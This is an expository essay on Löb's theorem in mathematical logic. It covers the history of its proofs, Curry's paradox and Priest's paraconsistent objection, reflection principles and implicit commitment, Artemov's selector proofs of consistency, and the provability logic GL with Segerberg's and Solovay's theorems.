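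Deriving Löb's theorem from Gödel's is not circular, even though Gödel's also follows from Löb's, because Gödel's theorem had a separate proof long before 1955. Gödel only sketched that proof, and according to *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016), the details first appeared in Hilbert and Bernays's textbook.

The two routes to Löb's theorem do differ in the logic they need. *From Tarski to Gödel* (2018) remarks that the theorem follows from Gödel's "in the classical case". The qualification is needed because intuitionistic logic, which rejects proof by contradiction in general, allows only the conclusion ¬¬P from the inconsistency of PA + ¬P. Getting from ¬¬P to P takes classical logic, and Löb's twelve-line proof does not use that step.

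Sources disagree about who first found the proof from Gödel's theorem. Koskensilta (2012) collected their attributions in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. George Boolos wrote that Saul Kripke was "perhaps the first" to make the observation, while Torkel Franzén credited Kreisel. Smorynski's history of the subject gave Kripke's discovery in 1967 as the earliest he knew of.

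Smorynski (2012) then wrote in the thread that he had found the proof himself at a conference in Kiel, in about 1974. Dana Scott told him there that Kreisel had discovered it some two decades earlier, but when Smorynski wrote to Kreisel, Kreisel denied ever having seen it. Smorynski supposes that Scott may have meant Kripke, but does not rule out that someone, "perhaps a later forgetful Kreisel", found the proof in the 1950s. Heck (2012) added that Boolos had once pointed out the table in a Harvard Square restaurant where Kripke showed him the argument in 1966. The best-supported answer is therefore that Kripke found the proof, in 1966 or 1967. The earlier date rests on Heck's memory of a conversation with Boolos many years before, and the evidence for Kreisel is a secondhand report that Kreisel contradicted.

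### The search for a proof that refers to itself

Even readers who accept that L is legitimate often find it hard to see what it has to do with P. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, conjecture that Löb's theorem has a more illuminating proof without L, in which the proof as a whole refers to itself. In outline:

1. This proof is a proof of P.
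2. Therefore □P.
3. By hypothesis, □P → P.
4. Therefore P.

Critch repeated the request online in *Open technical problem* in November 2022. His reason was that documents often refer to themselves without confusing anyone, as when a letter mentions "this letter", but a sentence that refers only to itself seems peculiar. His model was a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code.

This outline looks much more circular than Löb's proof, because line 1 is a claim that isn't established until line 4. Critch and his co-authors describe an informal argument on the same pattern as "manifestly a kind of circular argument", but hold that some circular arguments of this kind are valid. Still, a PA proof cannot simply assume that it is correct, so line 1 would have to be derived from PA's axioms.

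The replies to Critch concentrated on line 1. If PA justified it by checking the whole proof step by step, the check would need at least as many steps as the proof. Lines 2 to 4 would still have to follow, so the proof would be longer than itself. PA must therefore justify line 1 indirectly, by referring to some other proof of P. This is easy if we already have Löb's theorem. Let n be the code of the usual proof of P. PA verifies by calculation that n codes a proof of P, infers □P, and then gets P from the hypothesis. Critch agreed that this works but also that it would be cheating, since the usual proof still contains L.

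Some of the replies compared the problem to recursion in programming. The lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, has no built-in way for a function to refer to itself. The Y combinator supplies one. Given a function f, it produces an expression Y f that evaluates to f(Y f). The two expressions have the same value, but they must be different strings of symbols, since no finite expression of the form f(…) can have itself as its own argument. A comment on *Löb's Lemma* derives Löb's theorem in one line by essentially this construction, except that the function also receives a quotation of its argument.

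The comparison suggests that any self-referring proof will need machinery much like that behind L. Critch accepted this, but still expected such a proof to exist and to help people who find L confusing. The replies showed that the four-line outline leaves out the hard part, but not that such a proof is impossible. Later work has mostly kept the self-referential sentence. Critch's lemma starts from it, and so does *A proof of inner Löb's theorem*, a short post from 2023. Duclaux and colleagues settle or narrow down four open problems from the 2022 paper, but not this one.

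### Curry's paradox

The paradox at the end of Löb's paper concerns the sentence B, "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be any sentence. Suppose B is true. Then, as B says, if B is true, so is A, and therefore A is true. This shows that if B is true, then A is true, which is exactly what B says. So B is true, and A follows. Löb points out that the argument never uses the word "not", so it can test the consistency of formal systems that have no symbol for negation.

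The American logician Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this kind in 1942, though Löb does not cite him. Graham Priest (2021), in the review *Inference*, sets Curry's paradox beside Löb's theorem and asks why one is a paradox and the other a theorem. The paradox depends on the principle that True(S) ↔ S for every sentence S, which logicians call the T-schema. With it, the argument runs as follows:

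1. B ↔ (True(B) → A). This is how we chose B.
2. True(B) → (True(B) → A). The T-schema takes us from True(B) to B, and line 1 does the rest.
3. True(B) → A. The repeated condition is redundant.
4. B, by lines 1 and 3.
5. True(B), by the T-schema again.
6. A, by lines 3 and 5.

Lines 4 to 6 match the end of Löb's proof, where PA proves L, then □L, then P. The step from L to □L is sound because PA has already proved L, which is all D1 requires. The step from B to True(B) instead relies on the T-schema for B, a sentence that itself contains the word "true".

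The arguments also differ in how they remove the predicate. In Curry's paradox, the T-schema turns True(B) into B at line 2 without a further premise. PA has no general principle that turns □L into L. From □L it derives only □P, and to derive P from □P it needs the hypothesis, which it must prove separately for that P.

Löb's theorem can itself show that the T-schema is at fault. Suppose PA had a formula True for which it proved every instance of the T-schema. This formula would satisfy D1 to D3, so Löb's theorem would apply to it. PA would also prove True(P) → P for every P, so it would prove every sentence. If PA is consistent, it therefore has no such formula, as the logician Alfred Tarski showed. On the standard view, which Priest also traces to Tarski, truth comes in levels, and a truth predicate applies only to sentences of the level below. B contains the truth predicate that it applies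 to itself, so the T-schema does not cover it.

### Priest's objection from informal proof

Priest does not think this settles the matter. The standard view treats the T-schema as false for some sentences, but nobody thinks □P → P is false for any sentence, only that PA cannot prove some instances of it. And if "prove" has its everyday meaning of "establish", it seems true by definition that whatever is provable is true.

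With that meaning the paradox returns. Let G be the sentence "G is not provable". If G is provable, then it is true, and so it is not provable. Therefore G is not provable. This conclusion is G itself, so we have proved G, and G is provable. PA avoids the contradiction because it cannot prove the first step, □G → G. Priest replies that an axiom system for arithmetic is meant to capture the truths of arithmetic, which include all implications of this form. So we should want a system that proves them all without proving every sentence, and Löb's proof has to fail somewhere in such a system.

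Priest finds two rules that could be given up, contraction and modus ponens. Contraction infers A → B from A → (A → B). Löb's proof uses it to get from line 6 to line 8, as Curry's does at line 3, but Priest suspects that arithmetic without it would lose many standard results. He thinks giving up modus ponens is more promising. In standard mathematics, A → B means "not A, or B". In a paraconsistent logic, where a contradiction does not entail everything, A and "not A" can both hold while B does not. A → B then holds because "not A" does, so modus ponens fails.

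Priest reports that there are arithmetics with such a logic that prove every truth of standard arithmetic. They also prove □P → P for every P, and both Gödel's sentence and its negation, but they do not prove everything. Nobody knows whether they prove the Henkin sentence. The classical results can also fail in systems that are not paraconsistent. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* constructs a non-classical system in which Gödel's second theorem fails and there are infinitely many different Henkin sentences. In PA, all Henkin sentences are equivalent because PA proves every one of them.

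A letter to the editors of *Inference* agrees with Priest that Löb's theorem and Curry's paradox deserve the same treatment, but rejects his remedy. The proof that these arithmetics contain every standard truth uses mathematical induction, which in turn uses modus ponens. Priest had objected to proving facts about provability with a principle that those facts make unavailable, and the letter argues that he does the same with modus ponens. It adds that such a system contains nothing like the line-by-line deductions of ordinary mathematics. We can see from outside the system that the standard truths hold in it, but seeing this from outside relies on a more specialised notion of proof than the everyday one Priest set out to capture.

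The letter also discusses a less radical answer: separate two notions of provability, so that it is not provable in one sense that everything provable in the other sense is true. According to the letter, this is less disconcerting, but indexing the notions leads to an infinite regress and does not explain what kind of proof Gödel himself gave.

The distinction is enough for Löb's theorem, because □P means that P has a proof in PA, and a mathematician who argues that PA is sound is not giving a PA proof. Priest's argument shows that if the everyday notion of proof guarantees its own correctness, it cannot be provability in any single consistent system with classical logic that satisfies D1 to D3. The argument gives no reason to doubt any of the proof's twelve lines, because PA's logic includes both contraction and modus ponens.

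## What a formal system can prove about its own soundness (from the 1930s to 2026)

The usual argument that PA is sound is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth, so all its theorems are true. PA cannot even express this conclusion as a single sentence, because that requires a truth predicate, which Tarski showed PA lacks. The closest substitute is the soundness schema, also called local reflection, which consists of the sentences □P → P for every sentence P.

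By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it already proves, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove every instance of the schema. The online post *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* treats this as the theorem's whole content. A commenter pointed out that the title is weaker than the theorem. The title would be true if PA failed to prove even one instance, whereas Löb's theorem identifies exactly which instances PA fails to prove.

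PA can prove its own soundness for one particular proof at a time. For any number n and any sentence P, PA proves "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code a proof of P, then PA proves P, and the implication follows. If it does not, PA proves this by calculation, and the implication follows because its antecedent is false. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with first noticing this principle, known as explicit reflection. PA cannot in general prove □P → P, the same implication with "some number" in place of n. Several of the later disputes depend on this difference.

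### Why soundness asks for more than consistency

The soundness schema includes PA's consistency, Con(PA), as the instance □⊥ → ⊥, so Gödel's second theorem is Löb's theorem for P = ⊥.

The online post suggested that consistency also gives the rest of the schema. It argued that if □P → P fails, then P is provable but false, so ¬P is true, and by D1 ¬P is provable too, which makes PA inconsistent. This argument mistakes D1 for P → □P. D1 applies only to sentences that PA proves, and we know only that ¬P is true.

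Even with Con(PA) as a new axiom, some instances of the schema do not follow. Let P be □⊥, which gives the instance □□⊥ → □⊥. PA + Con(PA) refutes □⊥, so in that system the instance is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. The formula □□⊥ states that PA proves ¬Con(PA), which means that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. The instance therefore amounts to the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which that system does not prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

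### A consistent system that proves its own inconsistency

Let N be the consistent but unsound system from earlier, PA with ¬Con(PA) added as an axiom. N proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in N itself.

N proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but for each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) it also proves, by calculation, that the number does not code one. No contradiction follows, because a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many of these refutations.

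Logicians explain such systems with nonstandard models, which satisfy PA's axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary natural number. In a model of N, one of these extra elements satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", but it is not an actual proof because it does not correspond to any finite sequence of formulas.

N also refutes an instance of its own soundness schema, because it proves both that 0 = 1 is provable in N and that 0 ≠ 1. PA refutes no instance of its own schema, since all the instances are true and PA is sound. PA's failure to prove an instance therefore doesn't indicate that PA has a false theorem. The mathematician Edward Nelson, who rejected the usual picture of the natural numbers, tried to show that arithmetic is inconsistent. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) recounts that he did not succeed.

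Löb's theorem does not remove our reasons to trust PA. If PA proved the soundness schema, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own soundness, so such a proof could never show that a system is trustworthy. Our reasons to trust PA come from outside it. One is the argument from true axioms, which set theory can formalize. Another is Gentzen's consistency proof, which uses induction along the ordinals, an extension of the counting numbers past all the finite ones. The induction goes as far as ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. According to *The Code of Mathematics*, such proofs require new axioms that again generate incompleteness. A person who doubts PA must therefore decide whether the new induction is any more evident.

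### Adding the missing principles

Someone who believes that a system T is sound can add that belief to T as new axioms. There are three standard ways to do so, in increasing order of strength for PA:

- T + Con(T) adds the single sentence that T is consistent.
- T plus the soundness schema adds "if T proves P, then P" for every sentence P.
- T plus uniform reflection adds, for every formula φ(x), the sentence "for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

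The soundness schema is stronger than Con(PA) and proves a sequence of consistency statements. Let Con₁ be Con(PA), let Con₂ state that PA + Con₁ is consistent, and so on. The instance of the schema for ¬Conₙ is "if PA proves ¬Conₙ, then ¬Conₙ". Its contrapositive is "if Conₙ, then PA does not prove ¬Conₙ". The conclusion means that PA + Conₙ is consistent, which is Conₙ₊₁, so the schema lets us derive each statement from the one before it.

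A partial converse holds for Π₁ sentences, which state that every number passes some mechanical test, as Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA) do. According to *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020), every Π₁ sentence that PA proves with the soundness schema already follows from PA and the statements Con₁, Con₂, Con₃, …. This is no longer true for more complex sentences.

Uniform reflection is stronger still, as Goodstein's theorem shows. Every instance of PA's soundness schema follows from PA and at most one true Π₁ sentence. If PA proves P, it also proves □P → P. If PA does not prove P, then ¬□P is a true Π₁ sentence, and it implies □P → P. So everything PA proves with the schema follows from PA and the true Π₁ sentences, and by a standard result Goodstein's theorem does not. Yet PA does prove that, for every starting number, there is a PA proof that the Goodstein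 sequence from that number reaches zero. Gadsby lists this among several facts of the same form. Uniform reflection lets us drop the words "there is a PA proof that", which leaves Goodstein's theorem.

Löb's theorem limits all three extensions as it limits T, because each is also a formal system with a provability formula that satisfies D1 to D3. PA plus its soundness schema proves that whatever PA proves is so, but this does not cover proofs that use the new axioms.

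We could try to cover those proofs too by using the diagonal lemma to define a system S that consists of PA and all sentences of the form "if S proves P, then P". But then S proves the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for every P, so it proves every sentence.

### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

In 1939, Alan Turing asked what happens if we repeatedly add consistency statements to a system. The sequence starts with T₀ = PA, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). The union of these systems is T_ω. We can then add Con(T_ω) and continue through the ordinals. Turing proved that every true Π₁ sentence is provable at stage ω + 1 if we describe the axioms of stage ω in a suitable way.

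Let A be the sentence that every number passes a certain test. We define a system U whose axioms are those of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, plus Con(U) if some number fails the test. To keep the axioms mechanically recognizable, we can admit Con(U) only in versions padded to such a length that a search of the numbers up to that length finds one that fails. If A is true, no number fails, so U has exactly the axioms of T_ω.

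The next stage, U + Con(U), proves A. Suppose A is false. Then Con(U) is an axiom of U, so U proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove, U is inconsistent. This contradicts Con(U), so A holds.

The proof contains no information about the test. If A is false, U is inconsistent, and U + Con(U) still proves A, as it proves every sentence. We must already know that A is true to know that U is T_ω under another description and therefore safe to extend.

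Iterating the soundness schema does not reach further, although Turing hoped it would. As explained above, each new axiom at every stage follows from PA and true Π₁ sentences, so Goodstein's theorem never becomes provable. Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that if uniform reflection is iterated instead, every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some stage below ε₀.

This is consistent with Gödel's first theorem because the choice of description again supplies the missing information. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) gives two new proofs of the result and notes that Feferman, like Turing, relied on nonstandard definitions of the axioms. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that there are single paths through the stages along which every arithmetical truth eventually becomes provable. Any such path is harder to define than arithmetical truth. Feferman emphasized that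 these results have limited epistemic significance.

### Whether accepting PA commits one to its soundness

Feferman also thought that reflection principles make explicit something a person already accepts in accepting PA. It would be strange to assert all of PA's theorems while leaving open whether one of them is false. The philosopher Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis in 2015. The thesis is that anyone who accepts a system's axioms is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the system does not prove.

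Dean doubts the thesis because some philosophers of mathematics treat a particular system as the exact limit of what their position can justify. William Tait's account of finitism, which allows only the most elementary reasoning about finite objects, stops at a system weaker than PA. Daniel Isaacson holds that PA itself captures the truths we can reach from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. Dean calls a system epistemically stable if there is a coherent reason to accept it that does not oblige anyone to accept more.

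*The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* tries to reconcile the two sides. It proposes that accepting a system always commits us to a fixed "semantic core", which includes the claim that the system's axioms are true. This is compatible with stopping at PA, because getting from true axioms to true theorems requires induction on the length of proofs for a statement containing the word "true", and PA has no such instance of induction.

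Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, review their own argument that the commitment goes as far as uniform reflection. They assume two principles:

- Invariance: if a very weak system can show how to turn proofs in one system efficiently into proofs in another, then whatever the first commits us to, the second does too.
- Reflection: if a very weak system proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then accepting that system commits us to "for every x, φ(x)".

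The argument begins with explicit reflection, the fact that for all numbers n and m, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ(m), then φ(m)". Adding all these sentences to PA as axioms proves nothing new, so by invariance it brings no new commitments. But every instance is now an axiom, so by the second principle we are committed to uniform reflection for φ, the general statement that for all n and m, if n codes a proof of φ(m), then φ(m).

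The result is surprising because neither principle leads beyond PA on its own. Together they let us generalize from sentences that PA proves one at a time, which PA itself cannot always do. A defender of stability could reject the combination by arguing that we accept the added sentences only because PA proves each one, and that relabelling them as axioms gives us no reason to accept the generalization. The argument therefore moves the disagreement to the second principle without ending it. If we accept both principles, the same reasoning applies to our new commitments, and Łełyk and Nicolai use this to justify iterating uniform reflection. Their earlier paper, *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), argues that if we are justified in believing the axioms, we are also justified in believing the reflection principle.

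Brauer (2022) defends the thesis for the soundness schema alone, with an argument based on mathematical certainty. Leon Horsten, with Martin Fischer and Carlo Nicolai, took another approach in 2021, arguing that we can be entitled to rely on such principles without first proving or testing them. They extend arithmetic with a truth predicate and a hierarchy of reflection principles. According to *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026), this process stops yielding new theorems at Γ₀, an ordinal far beyond ε₀.

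The system N shows why the thesis should not be read too broadly. N is consistent, but adding its own soundness schema makes it inconsistent, because N proves that 0 = 1 is provable in N. Adding a system's soundness to it is therefore safe only if we already had good reason to accept the system. Both sides agree that the soundness schema does not follow logically from PA, as Löb's theorem shows. They disagree about what else a rational person who accepts PA ought to accept.

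### Weak systems that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem depends on how we express consistency and on which derivability conditions hold. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, describes it as a collection of several theorems. "0 = 1 is not provable" and "no sentence is provable together with its negation" both express consistency, but conditions that make one unprovable may not be enough for the other. Feferman had found that PA proves its own consistency under some unusual definitions of its axioms. One such definition counts a sentence as an axiom only if the axioms up to that point are consistent. This definition picks out exactly PA's axioms, but PA cannot prove that it does.

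The logician Dan Willard found exceptions that do not depend on such a definition. We can use the diagonal lemma to write an axiom meaning "no proof from these axioms, including this one, ends in 0 = 1". Adding it to PA produces an inconsistent system, because the new system proves its own consistency. Willard looked for systems weak enough to stay consistent when such an axiom is added.

Willard's systems give up some of the usual guarantees that larger numbers exist. Some do not prove that every number has a successor. Others prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. D3 requires a system to verify its own proofs, and coding the verification takes much larger numbers than coding the proof, so a system that cannot prove that those numbers exist may fail to satisfy D3.

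Whether a system can prove its own consistency also depends on the type of proof. The systems without a successor for every number prove their consistency for ordinary proofs, which *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) calls Hilbert-style. Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent formal system containing Robinson arithmetic can prove its own consistency for such proofs. Willard's systems with addition instead use semantic tableaux, which prove a sentence by breaking its negation into cases until each case contains a contradiction. Tableaux have no rule of modus ponens, so we cannot simply join two proofs as D2 requires. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) surveys these systems and reports that they provably cannot establish that multiplication is defined for all integers.

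Each of Willard's systems proves □⊥ → ⊥ without proving ⊥, so Löb's theorem fails for them. This does not contradict the theorem, because the systems do not satisfy its hypotheses, and it offers no way to avoid the theorem for PA, which contains Robinson arithmetic. The systems also give little independent reason to trust them, since each has its own consistency as an axiom. The reason to trust them is Willard's proof, carried out outside the systems, that adding this axiom keeps them consistent. The set theory in the 2019 paper improves on this in one respect, because it proves its own Hilbert-style consistency from axioms about sets, none of which mentions proofs.

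### Artemov's argument that PA proves its consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it shows consistency to be unprovable. David Hilbert, who wanted to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means, had asked for an operation that shows any given derivation to be free of contradiction, and for a proof that the operation always succeeds. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov therefore treats the consistency of PA as a series of sentences C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) states that n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1. Con(PA), by contrast, is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)".

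PA proves each C(n) by calculation, but Artemov does not count this as a proof of the series, because we may need more than PA to see that every calculation comes out right. He asks for a selector proof, which consists of a computable function s and a PA proof that, for every x, s(x) codes a PA proof of C(x). His function works as follows:

1. Given a derivation d, compute a bound n on the logical complexity of its formulas.
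2. Using PA's truth predicate for formulas up to complexity n, prove in PA that every axiom in d is true and that every rule in d preserves truth.
3. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true by this predicate, and conclude that d does not end in 0 = 1.

The truth predicate changes with d, so these proofs do not combine into a single proof of Con(PA). PA proves "for every x, C(x) has a PA proof", but it would need a case of uniform reflection to conclude "for every x, C(x)". In *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency, in which all the selected proofs use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite parts, so a compact selector proof would let PA prove Con(PA).

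Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues further that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency, because in a nonstandard model "for every x" also covers the extra elements, which code no real proofs. But "for every x" covers those elements in every general statement in PA's language, such as the commutativity of addition, and mathematicians do not usually conclude that PA expresses such statements incorrectly.

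When Artemov first circulated the argument in 2019, Chow (2019) replied in *Forward*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, that results of this kind were long familiar. For each finite set of its own axioms, for example, set theory proves that the set has a model. Heck made a sharper objection in the same forum. If a system T contains Robinson arithmetic, then for every number n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1. If n does code such a proof, T proves everything, including that n does not code one. If n does not, T confirms this by calculation. A fragment of PA can prove that T does this for every n, even when T is PA with 0 = 1 as an added axiom.

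Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov himself rejected. He holds that a proof of consistency must include a genuine mathematical argument, and his 2026 paper excludes functions that, as in Heck's argument, exploit a contradiction when they find one. He grants that this takes an informal judgement, but points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs one, to exclude Rosser's formula. The reply is fair, but it means that the formal result alone does not establish that PA is consistent.

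Gadsby does not take sides, but his results show how weak the formal requirement for a selector proof is. A system T has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). When W is T, the condition becomes Con(T) → Con(T), an instance of "if A, then A". He also notes that Artemov's method works for any mechanically axiomatized system with the necessary truth predicates. N is such a system, so it has a selector proof of its own consistency as well as an ordinary proof that it is inconsistent.

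By the same criterion, PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed, although it has one for some weaker extensions. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* extends Artemov's construction to set theory. It takes a more moderate view of the construction's importance, treating selector proofs as an intermediate level between checking each instance and proving the general sentence, and not as a challenge to Gödel's theorem.

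Artemov claims in his 2026 paper that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. But he shows that selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so PA still proves □P → P only for the sentences P that it proves. A program that uses PA can rely on explicit reflection when it has a particular proof of P to check. If it has only the assertion that some proof of P exists, PA gives it no general way to conclude P.

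## Löb's theorem as a law of provability logic (from the 1960s to 2026)

Löb's proof works for every sentence P and uses only D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma. We can therefore treat □ as a logical symbol, like "if" and "not", and ask which general laws it obeys. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) traces this idea to a short 1933 paper by Gödel, which used an operator for "provable" to explain intuitionistic logic in classical terms. That operator obeyed □P → P, as provability in the everyday sense should. Gödel's second theorem shows that PA does not prove this law for its own □. The laws that PA does prove for □ were not established until 1976.

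### Worlds and accessibility

Modal logic adds □ to propositional logic. Its formulas are built from letters P, Q, …, the absurdity ⊥, the conditional → and the box □, and ¬A abbreviates A → ⊥. Saul Kripke developed the usual models for it around 1960. A model has a set of worlds, arrows between some of them, and a list of the letters true at each world. A world y is accessible from x if an arrow runs from x to y. The formula □A is true at x if A is true at every world accessible from x, and the other connectives work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. If no arrows leave x, we can call x a dead end. Every formula □A is true at a dead end, even □⊥, because there is no accessible world where A could fail.

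Three basic logics correspond to increasingly strict conditions on the arrows:

- K has all tautologies and the axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Its rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which allows us to infer □A once we have proved A. Its theorems are true in every model.
- K4 adds □A → □□A, which is true in every transitive model, where an arrow from x to y and one from y to z always come with an arrow from x to z.
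- S4 also adds □A → A, which is true in every model where each world has an arrow to itself.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, match these principles with the derivability conditions: D1 is necessitation, D2 is the axiom of K, and D3 is □A → □□A. The modal counterpart of Löb's theorem is Löb's axiom:

□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem implies that PA proves every instance of this axiom. Let Q be the formula □(□P → P) → □P, and assume □Q and □(□P → P). D3 gives □□(□P → P). Combining this with □Q gives □□P by D2, and combining □□P with □(□P → P) gives □P, again by D2. So PA proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

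Löb's axiom fails in a model with a single world w that has an arrow to itself, if P is false at w. Since P is false at the only accessible world, □P is false at w. This makes □P → P true at w, and so □(□P → P) is true there too. The axiom therefore has a true antecedent and a false consequent at w.

Löb's axiom fails in this model, so it is not a tautology, since tautologies are true at every world of every model. The model's only arrow runs from w to w, so it is reflexive and transitive, as S4 requires. Therefore none of K, K4 and S4 proves the axiom.

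Two trivial claims resemble Löb's theorem. The first, "If PA proves P, then PA proves P", becomes □P → □P, a tautology. The second, the theorem's converse, becomes □P → □(□P → P), which K proves by applying necessitation and its axiom to the tautology P → (□P → P). Unlike Löb's axiom, neither expresses anything specific to provability.

### Which models satisfy the axiom

Löb's axiom is true at every world in a pattern of worlds and arrows, no matter which sentence letters are true at each world, exactly when the arrows are transitive and no path of arrows goes on forever. A loop counts as an endless path because we can go round it forever.

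To see that these conditions are enough, suppose □P is false at x. Then P is false at some world accessible from x. If P is also false at a world accessible from that one, we move there, and we repeat this as long as we can. The path must stop at some world y where P is false but P is true at every world accessible from y. At y, □P is true and P is false, so □P → P is false. By transitivity, y is accessible from x, so □(□P → P) is false at x and the axiom holds there.

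Both conditions are also necessary. If there is an endless path, let P be false at the worlds on it and true everywhere else. Each world on the path has an arrow to the next, so □P is false there. This makes □P → P true at every world, so the axiom fails on the path. The one-world countermodel is the simplest case.

If the arrows are not transitive, there are worlds x, y and z with arrows from x to y and from y to z but none from x to z. Let P be false at y and z only. Then □P is false at both x and y. Since □P is false at y, □P → P is true there. It is also true at every other world accessible from x, because P is true at those worlds. The axiom therefore fails at x.

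GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is the logic K with Löb's axiom added. Since the axiom forces the arrows to be transitive, we should expect GL to prove □P → □□P without a separate axiom. Saitou and Noguchi call the derivation "a tedious puzzle" and add the formula as an axiom, but the derivation is short if we apply Löb's axiom to "P and □P".

1. K proves P → (□Q → Q), because □Q implies □P.
2. By necessitation and the axiom of K, □P → □(□Q → Q).
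3. By Löb's axiom for Q, □P → □Q.
4. □Q implies □□P, so □P → □□P.

Krister Segerberg proved that the theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that are true throughout every finite transitive model in which no world has an arrow to itself. In a finite model, an endless path must return to some world, and transitivity then gives that world an arrow to itself, so excluding such arrows excludes endless paths. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) verifies Segerberg's result with a proof checker. We can therefore decide mechanically whether GL proves a formula by searching for a proof and a finite countermodel at the same time until one turns up.

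### A three-world chain

Löb's axiom is a form of mathematical induction. One example has three worlds, 2, 1 and 0, with an arrow from each world to every lower-numbered world. If □(□P → P) is true at world 2, then □P → P is true at worlds 1 and 0.

- World 0 is a dead end, so □P is true there, and therefore P is too.
- Only world 0 is accessible from world 1, and P is true at world 0. So □P is true at world 1, and therefore P is too.
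- P is now true at both worlds accessible from world 2, so □P is true at world 2.

On this chain, □P at world n means that P is true at every world below n. So □P → P at world n is the induction step that if P holds for all smaller numbers, it holds for n. This induction needs no separate base case, because no world lies below 0, so □P holds there trivially and the step gives P. The one-world loop has no bottom world where the induction could start.

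Dead ends also help to explain why it is so hard for PA to prove □P → P. They correspond to the nonstandard models from the last section in which PA counts as inconsistent. In such a model □P is true for every P, so □P → P holds only if P does. If PA proves the implication, P must therefore hold in all of these models. This is the step for world 0. By Löb's theorem, P also holds in every other model of PA.

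### Adding soundness to GL

Suppose we add □P → P to GL as an axiom for every P, and keep the rule of necessitation. Then, for any P:

1. □P → P, by the new axiom.
2. □(□P → P), by necessitation.
3. □P, by Löb's axiom.
4. P, by the new axiom again.

The enlarged logic proves every formula, including ⊥. The same result follows from the models, because □P → P requires every world to have an arrow to itself and Löb's axiom allows no world to have one. Some logics of belief, used in later work on agents, avoid this by dropping one of the principles involved.

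The derivation fails at line 2 if we drop necessitation. Adding □P → P to the theorems of GL and allowing modus ponens as the only rule of inference gives a consistent logic called GLS, or S in some of the literature. In GLS we may use the soundness of PA as a premise, but we may not infer that PA proves it.

### Solovay's theorem

We connect these logics with PA by assigning an arithmetical sentence to each letter and reading □ as Prov. Each assignment turns a modal formula into a sentence of arithmetic. For example, if P stands for Goldbach's conjecture, then □P → P becomes "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

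Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves it under every such reading. One direction is easy, since PA satisfies D1 to D3 and proves every instance of Löb's axiom. For the other direction, Solovay had to show that every formula GL does not prove has a reading that PA does not prove.

He started from a finite countermodel to A, in which A is false at a world r from which every other world is accessible. He added a starting point s from which all these worlds are accessible, and defined a computation that moves through the model. It begins at s and goes through the numbers in order. Whenever it reaches a number that codes a PA proof of "the computation does not end at j", and j is accessible from its current position, it moves to j. The definition refers to the computation's own final position, which the diagonal lemma permits. Every path in the model is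 finite, so the computation eventually stops moving.

In fact, the computation never leaves s. If it ended at some other world j, it would have moved there because PA proves that it does not end at j, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore never proves "the computation does not end at j" for any j in the countermodel, since the computation would then leave s.

Solovay interprets each letter as the statement "the computation ends at one of the worlds where this letter is true". He showed that if a formula is false at any world j in the countermodel, PA proves "if the computation ends at j, then the formula is false" under this interpretation. So PA proves that if the computation ends at r, then A is false. If PA also proved A, it would prove that the computation does not end at r, but we have just shown that PA cannot prove this.

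For example, the countermodel for □P → P is a single dead end r where P is false. Since P is true at no world, Solovay's method interprets it as a contradiction, and □P → P becomes the statement that PA is consistent. The sentence "the computation ends at r" is true exactly if PA proves its negation, which turns out to be equivalent to PA being inconsistent. The method thus recovers the standard example of an instance of soundness that PA cannot prove.

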